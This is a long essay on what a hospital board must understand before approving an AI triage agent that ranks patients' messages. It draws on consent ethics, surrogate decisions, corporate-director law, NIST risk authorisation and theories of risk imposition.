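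Suppose instead that the developer never tested messages in broken English. Bromwich and Millum considered a similar case, in which a researcher tells a volunteer about risks A, B and C, the only ones she knows. She has missed risk D, which has been widely reported in medical journals, because she hasn't kept up with them. They said she has failed in her professional duty to know and has wronged the volunteer. But her ignorance gave her no control over his decision, so his consent may still be valid. By the same reasoning, the developer was negligent not to test, but the board's approval may still be valid.

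The patients suffer the same harm in both cases. And if a developer has to disclose only what it knows, every test it runs may add to what it must tell its customers, so a developer that wants to disclose little has a reason to test less.

Bromwich and Millum closed part of this gap in a footnote by counting wilful ignorance, but not negligent ignorance, as illegitimate control. If an engineer proposed the test and a manager refused because the result might scare off hospitals, the developer is as much to blame as if it had hidden the result. If nobody thought of the test, the developer was merely negligent. A company that never considers patients with poor English is therefore judged less harshly than one that considers them and chooses not to investigate. The board could rarely tell which had happened, since the evidence would be in the developer's emails.

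Dougherty's duty fits the case better, because it covers what a developer should have known as well as what it knew. But someone would still have to say how much testing is reasonable to expect.

The same gap exists between the hospital and its patients. If the hospital only has to tell patients what it knows about the agent, a board that never opens the system card will have very little to tell them.

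### A low bar for people who bear little of the risk

The board could meet Millum and Bromwich's three requirements in about two minutes. Its members must understand that they are voting on whether to approve the agent, that they can vote no, and that software will read patients' messages and records and decide who waits. On this view, if the developer has been honest and clear, a member who slept through the discussion of error rates has still given valid approval.

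This seems tolerable in Dawn's case because, as Bromwich and Rid argued, competent adults are free to make poor decisions, and a participant who gives lazy consent puts herself at risk. But when a board member is lazy, the risk falls on the woman with the blood clot.

The duty to help people decide well, which protected Billy, may not protect her either. Researchers owe this duty to the person who decides, and it grows with what that person has at stake. Board members have a budget and perhaps their seats at stake. On a literal reading, a developer would owe a board rather little help, even if the board's mistake could kill a patient.

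Millum and Bromwich were writing about people who consent for themselves, so none of this refutes what they say about Dawn or Billy. But it does cast doubt on whether their low standard can simply be applied to a board. Parents who consent to a child's operation are in a position more like the board's, because they sign the form but the child has the operation.

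## The view that deciding for others demands more understanding than deciding for oneself

A woman who is about to have her gall bladder out can tell the surgeon that she would rather not hear what might go wrong, and many surgeons would respect that. If she said the same before an operation on her six-year-old son, most would probably ask her to sit down and listen. The difference suggests an argument for holding a hospital board to a higher standard than a patient:

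1. An adult may decline information about risks to herself and still go ahead.
2. She may do this because the loss, if it comes, will be hers.
3. When someone accepts a risk for other people, the loss will be theirs, so she may not decline the information.
4. She must therefore understand whatever those people would have needed to understand to decide for themselves.

Someone could accept Millum and Bromwich's low bar for patients and still use this argument to set a high bar for boards.

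The second step isn't quite right. If the woman has three children and no partner, her death would be their loss too, yet few people think she must study the risks for their sake before her consent counts. She may be careless probably because she has the right to make decisions about her own body, for any reason or none. A board's authority is different because it controls the inbox so that patients get care, and if it is careless with that control, it fails at its job. With this correction, the third step still holds.

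The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. The best objection is that someone can have a duty to take care with other people's safety without having to understand the risks herself. A father who agrees to his son's anaesthetic knows almost nothing about the drugs. He relies on an anaesthetist who understands them, and the boy is safer than if his father had spent a weekend reading about them and relied on his own view. Other people are safe when somebody competent has understood the risks, and that person needn't be the one who accepts them. Relying on someone else's understanding for good reasons, or warranted deference, may be all that a board can manage with a frontier model.

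But the hospital has no equivalent of the anaesthetist, because nobody there or at the developer knows both the model and the patients. An engineer also can't tell the board how many painful delays are worth the savings from leaving three posts unfilled. So a weaker form of the fourth step still holds. The board must know which parts of the risk someone else has understood, why it should believe that person, and which parts nobody has examined. It must also weigh the harms against the benefits itself.

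People already decide for others in many roles, and the rules for four of those roles give some idea of how much understanding society has demanded.

### Parents and other surrogates

When a patient can't decide, many Western countries give her surrogate three standards to apply in order, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*. If the patient wrote down her wishes, the surrogate should follow them. If she didn't, the surrogate uses substituted judgment and makes the decision the patient would have made. A surrogate who knows too little to do that uses the best-interests standard and picks the option with the best likely outcome. Small children have no settled views about surgery, so parents mostly use the best-interests standard.

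Substituted judgment requires the surrogate to know both the patient and the treatment. To test how well surrogates do, researchers describe an imaginary illness to a patient, such as a stroke that leaves her in a coma and on a ventilator, and ask whether she would want treatment. Then they ask the surrogate to guess her answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a systematic review that put surrogates' accuracy at 68 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for random guesses on yes-or-no questions. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law, and earlier conversations about treatment made no significant difference. The evidence on conversations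 is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which found a median accuracy of 71 per cent, includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences did much better.

Percentages like these can make surrogates seem better at predicting patients' choices than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered what to do after a stroke. Surrogates correctly predicted patients' choices about a clot-dissolving drug 96 per cent of the time, but only because nearly everyone wanted it. When the choice was whether to join a conventional clinical trial, surrogates said yes for 27 patients, 18 of whom had said no. Deploying an AI agent is more like entering people in a trial than giving them a standard drug.

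These studies measure whether surrogates know what patients want, so they are little evidence of whether surrogates understand the risks. But they add a reason, missing from the numbered argument, why deciding for others takes more understanding. A patient who decides for herself has to learn about the treatment, but she already knows how much she minds pain, or waiting, or having software read her messages. Someone who decides for her has to learn that too. So a board member who reads everything a careful patient would read still has more to learn, and her confidence is a poor guide to whether she has learned it. In another study, of African-American dialysis patients, surrogates and patients agreed on the goals of end-of-life care in only 35 per cent of cases, and agreement had little to do with how confident the surrogates felt.

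The rules are vaguer about how well a surrogate must understand the medical facts. In *What is in a Name?*, Nicholls, Etchegary and colleagues (2019) interviewed 32 parents, 19 health professionals and 17 policy-makers in two Canadian provinces about the blood test that screens newborn babies for disease. Interviewees used "informed consent" and "implied consent" for quite different procedures. The procedures differed in, among other things, what parents had to do to get information and whether they had to discuss and understand it before deciding. This suggests that interviewees had no shared rule for what parents must do, even in one of the most routine decisions anyone makes for a child, though interviews about terminology can't show what parents understood.

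A surrogate's authority also seems to depend on more than accuracy. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers asked 26 experienced surrogates about algorithms that would predict what a patient wanted. Twenty-one supported the idea, but a recurring view was that surrogates should decide how to use the prediction. Most of them were presumably relatives of the patient, and a hospital board has no such tie to the woman with the sore calf. The board also can't apply substituted judgment to thousands of strangers, and the best-interests standard doesn't determine whose message goes first.

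### Gatekeepers who let researchers in

A gatekeeper's position is closer to the board's, because a gatekeeper speaks for people who can mostly speak for themselves. In a cluster randomised trial, researchers assign whole groups, such as hospital wards, schools or towns, to one treatment or another, often before meeting anyone in them. If the treatment is an anti-smoking campaign on the radio, residents can't easily opt out. Researchers have therefore sometimes asked a gatekeeper, someone in charge of the group, to agree on everyone's behalf.

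Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues (2012), in *The Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials*, said that gatekeepers should not consent on participants' behalf. Someone who consents for another person must know that person's values and beliefs well, and normally does so only because the person can't decide. A head teacher, for example, doesn't know her staff that well, and they can decide for themselves. She may give permission for the school to take part if her post gives her the authority and the people in the school recognise it. She would consider whether staff have the time, what the trial would cost, and whether teachers and pupils are likely to be willing. The participants must still consent for themselves, unless an ethics committee waives the requirement. It may do so only if the study would otherwise be unfeasible and adds no more than minimal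 risk, roughly the risks of daily life.

The recommendations on gatekeepers don't specify how well the head teacher must understand the risks to pupils, and don't need to, because an ethics committee must also review the trial. Weijer and colleagues also wanted researchers to consult the group, for instance at public meetings or through an advisory board, though the researchers may reject its advice for good reasons. They warned that an organisation's interests may conflict with those of its patients, and that a gatekeeper may be unable to consider everyone. Trial researchers interviewed for *Researchers' perceptions of ethical challenges in cluster randomized trials* had trouble identifying a gatekeeper with legitimate authority to enrol a town or a social group, and were unsure how far such authority went.

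The comparison doesn't hold when there is no committee. Suppose the hospital gave the agent to half its clinics, chosen at random, to find out whether AI triage works in general. Under the Ottawa Statement, the patients would be research participants because the trial changes how care reaches them. A committee would have to approve the trial, and the patients would have to consent unless the committee waived consent. If the board instead gave the agent to every clinic to improve the hospital's own service, this generally wouldn't count as research and none of these rules would apply. The hospital would therefore need less permission, even though more patients would be exposed to the agent.

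### Company directors

The best-known ruling on an uninformed board is the Supreme Court of Delaware's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), about the sale of Trans Union, a company that leased railway wagons. In September 1980 its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, looked for a buyer. The shares were trading at about $38. He settled on a price of $55 after having the company's controller work out whether a buyer who borrowed most of the money could repay it at that price. He took the figure to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially, who agreed to pay it and wanted an answer within three days.

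Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon the next day, a Saturday, and told almost nobody why. He spoke for twenty minutes but didn't mention that he had proposed the price himself or how he had arrived at it. Copies of the merger agreement came too late for anyone to study. The chief financial officer said that $55 was at the beginning of the fair range, and nobody asked him why or asked to see his figures. The directors approved the sale after about two hours. Neither Van Gorkom nor any other director had read the agreement when he signed it that evening at a party he was giving for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera.

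The directors were experienced. Four of the five outside directors ran companies, the fifth had been dean of the University of Chicago's business school, and nobody accused the directors of dishonesty. Normally they would have been protected by the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors informed themselves and acted in good faith, and don't second-guess their decisions. The Delaware Supreme Court withdrew that protection because the directors had been grossly negligent in failing to learn "all material information reasonably available to them". Much of its reasoning resembles the numbered argument. A director acts "on behalf of others", so honesty is not enough, and she must look critically at what people tell her.

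The judges also limited how far directors may rely on reports from the company's officers. A report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance", and Van Gorkom's talk didn't, because he had never read the document he was describing. A hospital board that approved its agent after a short talk from an IT manager who hadn't opened the system card would have much the same problem.

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's officers and employees. It also protects reliance on outside experts if the company chose them with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the experts' competence. This is a workable test of when deference is warranted, but an AI developer's sales team would probably be a poor fit for it. The team may be competent to describe the model, but not to judge how it will affect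 a particular hospital's patients, and the hospital didn't choose the team for impartial advice.

Directors who neglect this duty now face little legal risk, even though it sounds strict. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, courts consider how much time directors had, what they reviewed and how critically, and whether they sought expert advice. But courts intervene only for gross negligence, on the theory that stockholders don't want directors to be afraid of sensible risks. A company's charter may also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty. Since August 2022, charters have been able to extend this protection to certain officers (Zeberkiewicz and Greco, 2022, *Amendments to the DGCL Permit Officer Exculpation*).

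*Dodiya v. Franklin*, a Delaware Court of Chancery decision from August 2026, is an extreme example. The board of Whole Earth Brands knew that one director had leaked confidential information to the investment firm of his father, who was now trying to buy the company, and that the director had refused to promise not to do it again. According to the complaint, the board then sent him confidential papers about the sale and let him sit in on a briefing. The judge found it reasonably conceivable that the board had been grossly negligent, which now means something close to recklessness. The board therefore lost, at least at this early stage, a statutory protection for conflict-of-interest deals. Yet the judge dismissed the claims against all five directors who had no stake in the deal because, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *When the Safe Harbor Is Not Safe* (2026), the charter shielded them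 from damages for carelessness and the complaint didn't adequately allege bad faith.

A hospital board looks most like a company board, but the duty in these cases is not owed to patients. Delaware directors must inform themselves for the sake of the corporation and its stockholders. In corporations without stock, a form that suits charities, members take the stockholders' place, and patients are not normally members. A director who had studied the contract and the risk of lawsuits, but did not know how many women would wait three days with a bladder infection, might have done everything this law requires.

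### The official who signs for a federal computer system

Some US government officials have the explicit job of accepting risks to outsiders. Before a federal agency puts an information system into use, a senior "authorising official" must decide whether its security and privacy risks are acceptable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) sets out this procedure, which the White House budget office requires agencies to follow. The official must consider risks to the agency and also to individuals, other organisations and the nation.

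The people responsible for the system first assemble the security and privacy plans, assessors' reports on which safeguards fall short, a plan for fixing them, and an executive summary. The official goes through these with the agency's security officer and, if the system holds personal data, its privacy officer. She may need to question the assessors or the system's owner to reach what NIST calls "a thorough understanding of risk". She then approves or refuses, and can attach conditions. An approval expires on a set date unless the agency monitors the system continuously. A deputy may analyse the risk for her, but she can't delegate the decision to accept it to anyone else in the agency.

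When an outside company provides some of the safeguards, the agency must make sure the company supplies the information the official needs. Under a similar rule, the hospital board could not approve the agent while the developer kept the agent's error rates confidential.

NIST describes this step as a way of making a senior official accountable. It prescribes no test of what she has understood and no penalty for understanding very little. An official could sign after reading only the executive summary, and the file would look the same as if she had spent a week studying it.

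| Role | Decides for | Must know | How others check | What follows from ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent or other surrogate | One person who can't decide | The treatment, and the patient's wishes or interests | Conversation with the doctor, usually without a test | On the standard view, invalid consent; in practice, often nothing |
| Gatekeeper of a group in a trial | A school, ward or town, but not its individual members | The effects on the group, such as cost and staff time | An ethics committee reviews the trial, but nobody tests the gatekeeper | No stated penalty; the committee can still refuse the trial |
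| Director of a Delaware company | The corporation and its stockholders | All material information reasonably available | A court examines the process if someone sues | Loss of the business judgment rule if grossly negligent, but often no damages |
| Authorising official under NIST | The agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation | The remaining security and privacy risks, including known deficiencies | Assessors examine the system, and colleagues discuss the risks with the official | Her name is on the decision, but the step sets no penalty |

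### Which role is closest to a deployer's

The authorising official comes closest, because she accepts risks to people outside her organisation from a system that other people built and that she probably couldn't have built herself. NIST's answer to the problem of deference is also sensible. Specialists do the detailed work and must report the problems they find, and one named person must understand enough of it to decide. This matches the weaker form of the fourth step fairly well.

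But her job is narrower than the board's. She judges security and privacy, and an agent that is sound on both could still put a blood clot 140th in the queue. Her assessors can check a system against a catalogue of standard safeguards, whereas the hospital would first have to decide what "urgent" means. Many of the people affected can also vote out the government that employs her, while patients seldom choose a hospital's board.

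A surrogate has to ask what the patient herself would want, and that duty would correct one fault in the official's position. The board can't ask this about each patient, but before the vote it could ask a few dozen of them what they would want, much as Weijer and colleagues ask researchers to consult a town. The board would then know more about what it was risking, but it would still be accepting the risk for everyone it hadn't asked. Some philosophers think nobody may do that, however much they understand.

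## The view that only the people affected can accept the risk

A man puts one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at his sleeping neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out. Even if he understood the odds perfectly, that doesn't excuse him, because he risked her life without asking her. If the hospital board is in a similar position, it could study the AI agent for a year and still have no right to accept the risk for the woman with the sore calf.

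The board wants patients to get answers sooner, which is a much better reason than the man with the gun has. Whether that reason justifies the risk depends on why the Russian roulette is wrong.

### Why it is wrong to put someone at risk

In *The Realm of Rights*, the philosopher Thomson (1990) asked whether we have a claim against other people that they not put us at risk. Such a claim would explain why the roulette is wrong even though nobody gets hurt, but Thomson found it hard to set its limits. Suppose a man clearing his land throws a log onto the highway, and a neighbour who walks there every morning sees it in time. The man may have infringed the neighbour's claim, but Thomson didn't want to say that he had also infringed the claim of someone in Hong Kong who might have changed his plans, flown in and tripped over the log. Counting only high risks doesn't help either, because the log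 could have caused a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, and there is no single harm whose probability anyone could state.

Thomson concluded that we can explain why the roulette is wrong without appealing to a right. It is wrong because the man imposes a high risk without justification. On this account, a board with a good enough reason for imposing a risk may not need anyone's consent.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, thought the victim would see the game differently. No amount of fun could justify it, a passer-by could use force to stop it, and the state could punish the player. These are the usual signs that someone has infringed a right. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, also started from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, which holds unless something overrides it. In one of his examples, gas is leaking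 in a chemical factory. The only competent repairman would have a 90 per cent chance of dying if he fixed the leak. Otherwise the factory must release the gas over 10,000 neighbours, each of whom would have a one in 1,000 chance of dying. Releasing it would kill ten people on average, so anyone who only counts deaths must send the repairman in. Hansson thought a rational person could refuse to send the repairman, because doing so would be unfair to him.

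If Hansson is right, the board needs a reason it could give to each patient, and "most patients will be better off" isn't one.

### The paralysis objection

A right against risk seems to forbid nearly everything people do. Even making toast very slightly raises the chance that a fire will kill a neighbour. Hansson pointed out that if everyone could veto every risk, one resident could stop another from driving through town, and the driver could stop her from heating her house with coal. He called the result a "society of stalemates". At the hospital, one patient could veto the agent and another could veto the present queue, which would leave no permitted way to read the messages.

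The obvious fix is to exempt risks below some threshold. Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), concluded that the problem of paralysis seems fatal to the right unless someone can give an adequate account of that threshold. Smith gave two reasons why this is hard. One is that a threshold could permit Russian roulette. Suppose the limit is one in 500,000, and a man picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in one of its six chambers, and plays Russian roulette on his neighbour. The risk is one in 600,000, which is below the limit.

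The other reason is that a risk can be tiny for each person and large for a group. Smith borrowed an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, in which a man must get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, his one neighbour has a one in 1,000 chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river, a million people downstream each have a one in a million chance. A limit on each person's risk set between those figures would rule out the pond and allow the river, even though the chance that somebody downstream gets hurt is nearly two in three.

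The hospital's inbox is like the river example. If the agent handles 2,000 messages a week and causes one death or lasting injury every two years, the risk per message is about one in 200,000. A limit of one in 100,000 per message would exempt the agent despite these deaths and injuries.

McCarthy preferred to say that every risk infringes a right, but that good reasons can outweigh that right. For example, someone who suddenly falls ill may take a stranger's medicine to save his own life, even though the stranger has a right to it. Smith objected that this makes rights very weak, because a desire for toast would be enough to outweigh one.

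Smith proposes looking at how abnormal the harm would be as well as how improbable. We expect a special explanation, such as faulty wiring, if a toaster sets the house next door on fire, but not if a revolver with a bullet in it goes off. The agent looks rather bad by that standard, because it is known to misrank one urgent message in twenty, and another misranking would need no special explanation. But neither would a sick woman's three-day wait in a queue ordered by arrival, so the board can't avoid this kind of risk by voting no.

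### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson looked for a rule that would respect each person without stopping all traffic. If total benefits only had to exceed total risks, a factory's neighbours could bear all the pollution while the rest of the country got the goods. Requiring every risk to benefit everyone exposed to it would be too strict, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's drive.

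A pedestrian put at risk by drivers may still gain from a system in which everyone can drive. Risks can also be traded less directly. Someone who lives near one factory may use the products of another, whose neighbours use the products of the first. Hansson added a condition of fairness, because otherwise a society could give dangerous jobs to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Under the resulting rule, people may put someone at risk only within a system of risk-taking that benefits her and gives her a fair share of the gains.

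For the hospital, this means finding out who gains and who loses. Most patients might get faster answers, while older farmers who call their chest pain indigestion move further down the list. An average error rate would not show this difference. Hansson's rule therefore requires the board to understand more about the agent, even though the view started from the idea that no amount of understanding would be enough.

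A later method, from Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), first identifies who is exposed to the risk, who benefits and who decides, then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. Patients are exposed and may benefit, but don't decide. Board members decide and benefit from the savings, but are hardly exposed unless they use the portal themselves.

Hansson's rule avoids paralysis, but it no longer requires the farmers to agree to anything. It requires only that the arrangement be fair to them, and the board could judge that without ever speaking to a farmer.

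### Whether anyone could reasonably object

Contractualism, a moral theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, takes a similar view. It holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one somebody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on her own behalf, and her objection fails if every alternative would burden someone else much more. So it would be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because none of the ten million has a complaint as serious as his. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) applies this theory to AI, suggesting that AI systems should have goals and standards that nobody affected could reasonably reject.

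Contractualists disagree about when it is permissible to impose risks on others. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people live under such paths, and each has a one in a million chance of being hit by falling debris. "Ex ante" contractualists permit flying because, beforehand, Jeb can complain only about a tiny risk, which seems a weaker complaint than that of people who would be unable to fly if it were banned. "Ex post" contractualists consider the person whom the debris will foreseeably hit, whoever that turns out to be. Losing an arm is much worse than missing a holiday, so they would forbid flying unless the injury were compensated.

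The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another reply to Jeb. Although he gains nothing from air travel, he does gain from living in a society that lets people pursue their own goals, including his own way of life. The board could give patients a similar reply, but the argument is more convincing for a whole society than for one hospital's software, which the hospital could change next month.

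The ex post view is also a weaker objection to the agent than it first appears, because somebody will probably die waiting under the old queue too, and that person's complaint is just as serious. If two people would die under the queue and only one under the agent, most of us would choose the agent. Contractualists have trouble explaining why, because they don't add different people's complaints together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lifeguard who can save either five swimmers on one rock or one swimmer on another. On a simple reading of contractualism, the lifeguard should toss a coin.

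### Paying the people who get hurt

Compensation could make risky activities acceptable on either version. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for Jeb's injury. An airline fund could pay that sum to everyone hit by debris, or it could pay 50 cents in advance to each of the ten million people at risk and nothing more to the victims. Both schemes would cost about $5 million, and someone neutral about risk would judge them equally good beforehand. Endörfer thought it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that he has already had his 50 cents. Ex post contractualists can insist on the larger payment, and they then no longer have to ban flying.

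A hospital could promise to compensate patients whom the agent harms, but payment can't help a patient who has died, and the hospital often wouldn't know whom to pay. Hansson described three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five in every 1,000 people exposed. The first causes a rare liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1 to 1.5 per cent. Doctors can detect the increase but can't tell which patients would have fallen ill anyway. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10 to 10.5 per cent, an increase doctors can't distinguish from chance. The victims of the agent's worst errors may be identifiable, as with the first chemical, if someone reviews the records. Its most common harms, such as an infection that gets worse over three days, are probably more like those of the other two chemicals,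 so the patients affected would not be compensated.

### A say in the rules

Thomson noticed that the man with the log acted wrongly largely because the law forbids dumping logs on the highway. If the town had set aside a stretch of road for debris, he could have thrown his log there, even if his neighbour chose to walk past it every day. Public rules can therefore change which risks people may impose. That suggests giving the people affected a vote on the rules rather than a veto over each decision.

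Most calls for public consent to AI propose deciding collectively. In TDWI's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, the ethicist Brian Patrick Green observed that people who buy self-driving cars sign forms, but the pedestrians those cars might hit do not. Green thought it impractical to send everyone a consent form and looked to elected government and a society-wide conversation instead. Snyder Caron and Gupta (2020) argued in *The Social Contract for AI* that a social contract for the technology requires sufficient consensus in society, including awareness of how much risk the technology involves. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommended that several groups deliberate together on the limits for severe risks from frontier models. They consulted people from universities, companies, civil society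 and government.

These proposals are sensible, but they fall short of consent. A patient who voted against the winning party hasn't agreed to its rules on medical software, let alone to her hospital's use of an AI agent. Opinion surveys are even further from consent. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports on a survey of voters and experts about who should manage the risks of advanced AI and how fast development should go. Such answers can guide a government, but they don't show that any respondent accepts a particular risk, and no respondent can accept it for people who weren't asked.

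### When researchers cannot ask

Emergency medicine has had to find a substitute for consent, because an unconscious patient can't give it and her family may be too far away to ask. Kaye (2020) argued in *Why ‘understanding’ of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid consent, and that researchers must weigh it against other values. The paper is about emergency care for mothers and newborns, where even conscious patients may be too ill to follow an explanation.

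Since 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed some emergency trials without patients' consent. The patient's life must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial must offer her a prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must also consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place, announce its risks and expected benefits beforehand, publish the results, and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. The communities cannot veto a trial, but some trials have offered bracelets that residents can wear to opt out.

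The board could copy most of this fairly easily. But it would have less excuse than the emergency researchers for stopping there, because its patients are conscious and it can email them. It could let them ask for a human to read their messages. But a patient who opted out could still get a slower answer because the agent had ranked someone else's message above hers.

She would then be like a bystander in medical research, someone who never joined a trial but could be harmed by it. US research rules require ethics committees to weigh the risks to participants but include very little about risks to anyone else. This gap became obvious when scientists proposed infecting volunteers with Zika to test vaccines. The volunteers could consent for themselves, but they might infect a sexual partner, and the virus can badly damage a fetus. In 2017 an American ethics panel advised against going ahead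 at that point, partly because of the risk to bystanders. Since bystanders would not have consented, the panel insisted that the risk to them be kept low. A hospital could apply the same standard without contacting any patients.

### Consent to a system that nobody can explain

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further. He argues that nobody can consent to advanced AI, because people must understand what they consent to and nobody can explain or predict such systems. In an interview with The Great Simplification (2026), he described a neural network as a huge table of numbers and said researchers can work out what a single entry responds to, but not how the whole network reaches a decision. He also said that testers can check a flight-booking tool for predictable mistakes, but nobody could guarantee that the inventions of a system capable of new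 physics would be harmless. He wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence but does not object to narrow tools.

Not knowing how something works is a weak reason to deny that people can consent to it. Patients took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, but they could still know what it usually did. Similarly, the hospital could run the agent on several thousand old messages and compare its ranking with that of experienced nurses. A patient who heard the results would know roughly how often the agent fails, though not why. That uncertainty alone need not make her consent invalid, just as it need not for the volunteer who takes a drug whose dangers nobody has discovered.

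Systems that change after people agree to them are a harder case. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* describes AI that can alter how it works, so nobody knows what they are agreeing to when they consent. But the article adds that people seem able to give informed consent in other situations with the same problem. Marriage might be one, since nobody knows what their spouse will be like in twenty years, although they can usually leave.

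Yampolskiy's argument is much stronger for the superintelligence he has in mind. People would have no record of past results, no agreed limit to the harm, and perhaps no way to withdraw. Even then, a reckless person could say that she accepts whatever happens to her, but she couldn't accept it for her neighbours, and it is hard to imagine all of them agreeing. Their refusal would be a better argument against building the system than the fact that nobody can explain it.

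The hospital's agent falls somewhere between the flight-booking tool and the superintelligence. Its job is narrow, but the model behind it is general, and the agent has access to every patient's record. A test on old messages would show how well it ranks them but very little about what else it might do. Patients would also have to consider that the people reassuring them might be mistaken, which Hansson thought may be the largest part of the risk for anyone who isn't an expert. Before the hospital could honestly ask patients to agree, someone there would have to find out what the agent does, write it down, and say how sure they were.

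## The view that understanding must be written down and tested before deployment

A few years ago, a good written account of what a system does was fair evidence that its author understood it, because it was hard to write one otherwise. Now an IT manager at the hospital can get a sixty-page risk assessment of the agent from a chatbot in ten minutes and forward it to the board unread, and a board member can have a chatbot summarize it. The document would look perfect even if nobody involved had understood any of it.

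*Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) concludes that people who make such decisions should have to show what they understand, in a form that others can question. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a detailed method and tries it on a fictional robotics company. The other views are mostly about how much a decision-maker must understand, and this one adds that somebody else must be able to check that understanding.

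### Documents without understanding

Bloomfield comes from safety engineering, where companies that run dangerous systems write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear regulator treats the safety case partly as a way for a company to show that it understands its risks. According to Barrett and colleagues, a good safety case used to be enough to show that its writers understood the system, but companies are now in more of a hurry, which leaves reviewers less time, and AI tools can write a coherent argument even if nobody understands it. Bloomfield fears that automation "merely industrializes persuasive paperwork".

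Most of us feel sure we know how a zip works until somebody asks us to explain it step by step. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and Bloomfield thinks reviewers who read a fluent document can easily fall for it. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) describes a similar danger in software that AI helps to write. The "debt" is the gap between what the software does and what the people who maintain it can explain, and it matters when the software fails and nobody on hand can work out why. At the hospital, staff might be unable to tell a coroner why a dead woman's message was 140th in the queue.

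Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested whether making people explain AI-written code narrows this gap. Seventy-eight novice programmers worked on a small web application. Some had no AI, some could use an AI model freely, and some had to explain the model's code in their own words before they could add it. A second AI model marked each explanation and asked guiding questions if the explanation was poor. The two groups with AI did about equally well, and both produced better software than the group without. They then had 30 minutes to do maintenance work without AI. Of those who had used AI freely, 77 per cent failed, compared with 39 per cent of those who had been required to explain the code.

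This large difference suggests that having to explain something can produce understanding as well as reveal that it is missing. But the participants may have learned partly from the guiding questions. They were also beginners, about 22 years old on average, and they needed to repair code, which is a different skill from judging risks to patients.

Theoretical computer scientists have the same problem with research papers. STOC, a leading conference in the field, says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It therefore requires a video with every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting. Under its *Author Video Instructions*, an author must appear on screen and explain the main ideas for 20 to 30 minutes. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor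 talk alone. A hospital board, by contrast, can approve an AI agent without any member having to explain anything.

### What it means to understand something

Testing understanding requires a definition of it, and researchers on consent have not agreed on one. Bloomfield borrowed a definition from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Roughly, you understand a subject if you have a connected account of it that rests on facts, would change that account if the evidence changed, and can use it to work out things nobody has told you. De Regt (2018), reviewing Elgin's book *True Enough* under the same title, summed this up as know-how.

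By this definition, a board member who understands the supplier's 95 per cent figure can work out that if the agent misses two of 40 urgent messages in a normal week, it should miss about four when a flu outbreak doubles the number. She would also wonder whether the agent would still catch 95 per cent of them, since flu could change the kind of messages people send.

*Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (Elgin, 2022) argues that we often understand things through statements we know to be false. Physicists treat gas molecules as perfect spheres, and economists treat every car buyer as rational. Real buyers have quirks, but these cancel out across the market, and a model that included them all would hide the pattern. Elgin calls such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods" when they are true enough for the purpose and help us see something. She also thinks too much information can get in the way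 of understanding. If so, a board could learn more from one well-chosen page than from a two-hundred-page system card.

Whether a simplification is true enough depends on what it is for. The hospital could assume that the agent is equally likely to misrank any urgent message. That might be good enough for estimating how many mistakes to expect each week, but it would be useless for finding out who suffers from them. It would hide any tendency to make more mistakes about a particular group, such as older farmers with chest pain.

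Philosophers disagree about how important truth is to understanding. De Regt found Elgin's position rather vague, and *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* argues that the falsehoods are valuable only as a means to understanding and don't provide it themselves. The board can probably ignore this dispute, because either way somebody has to check that a simplification won't mislead the people who rely on it.

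### The Understanding Basis

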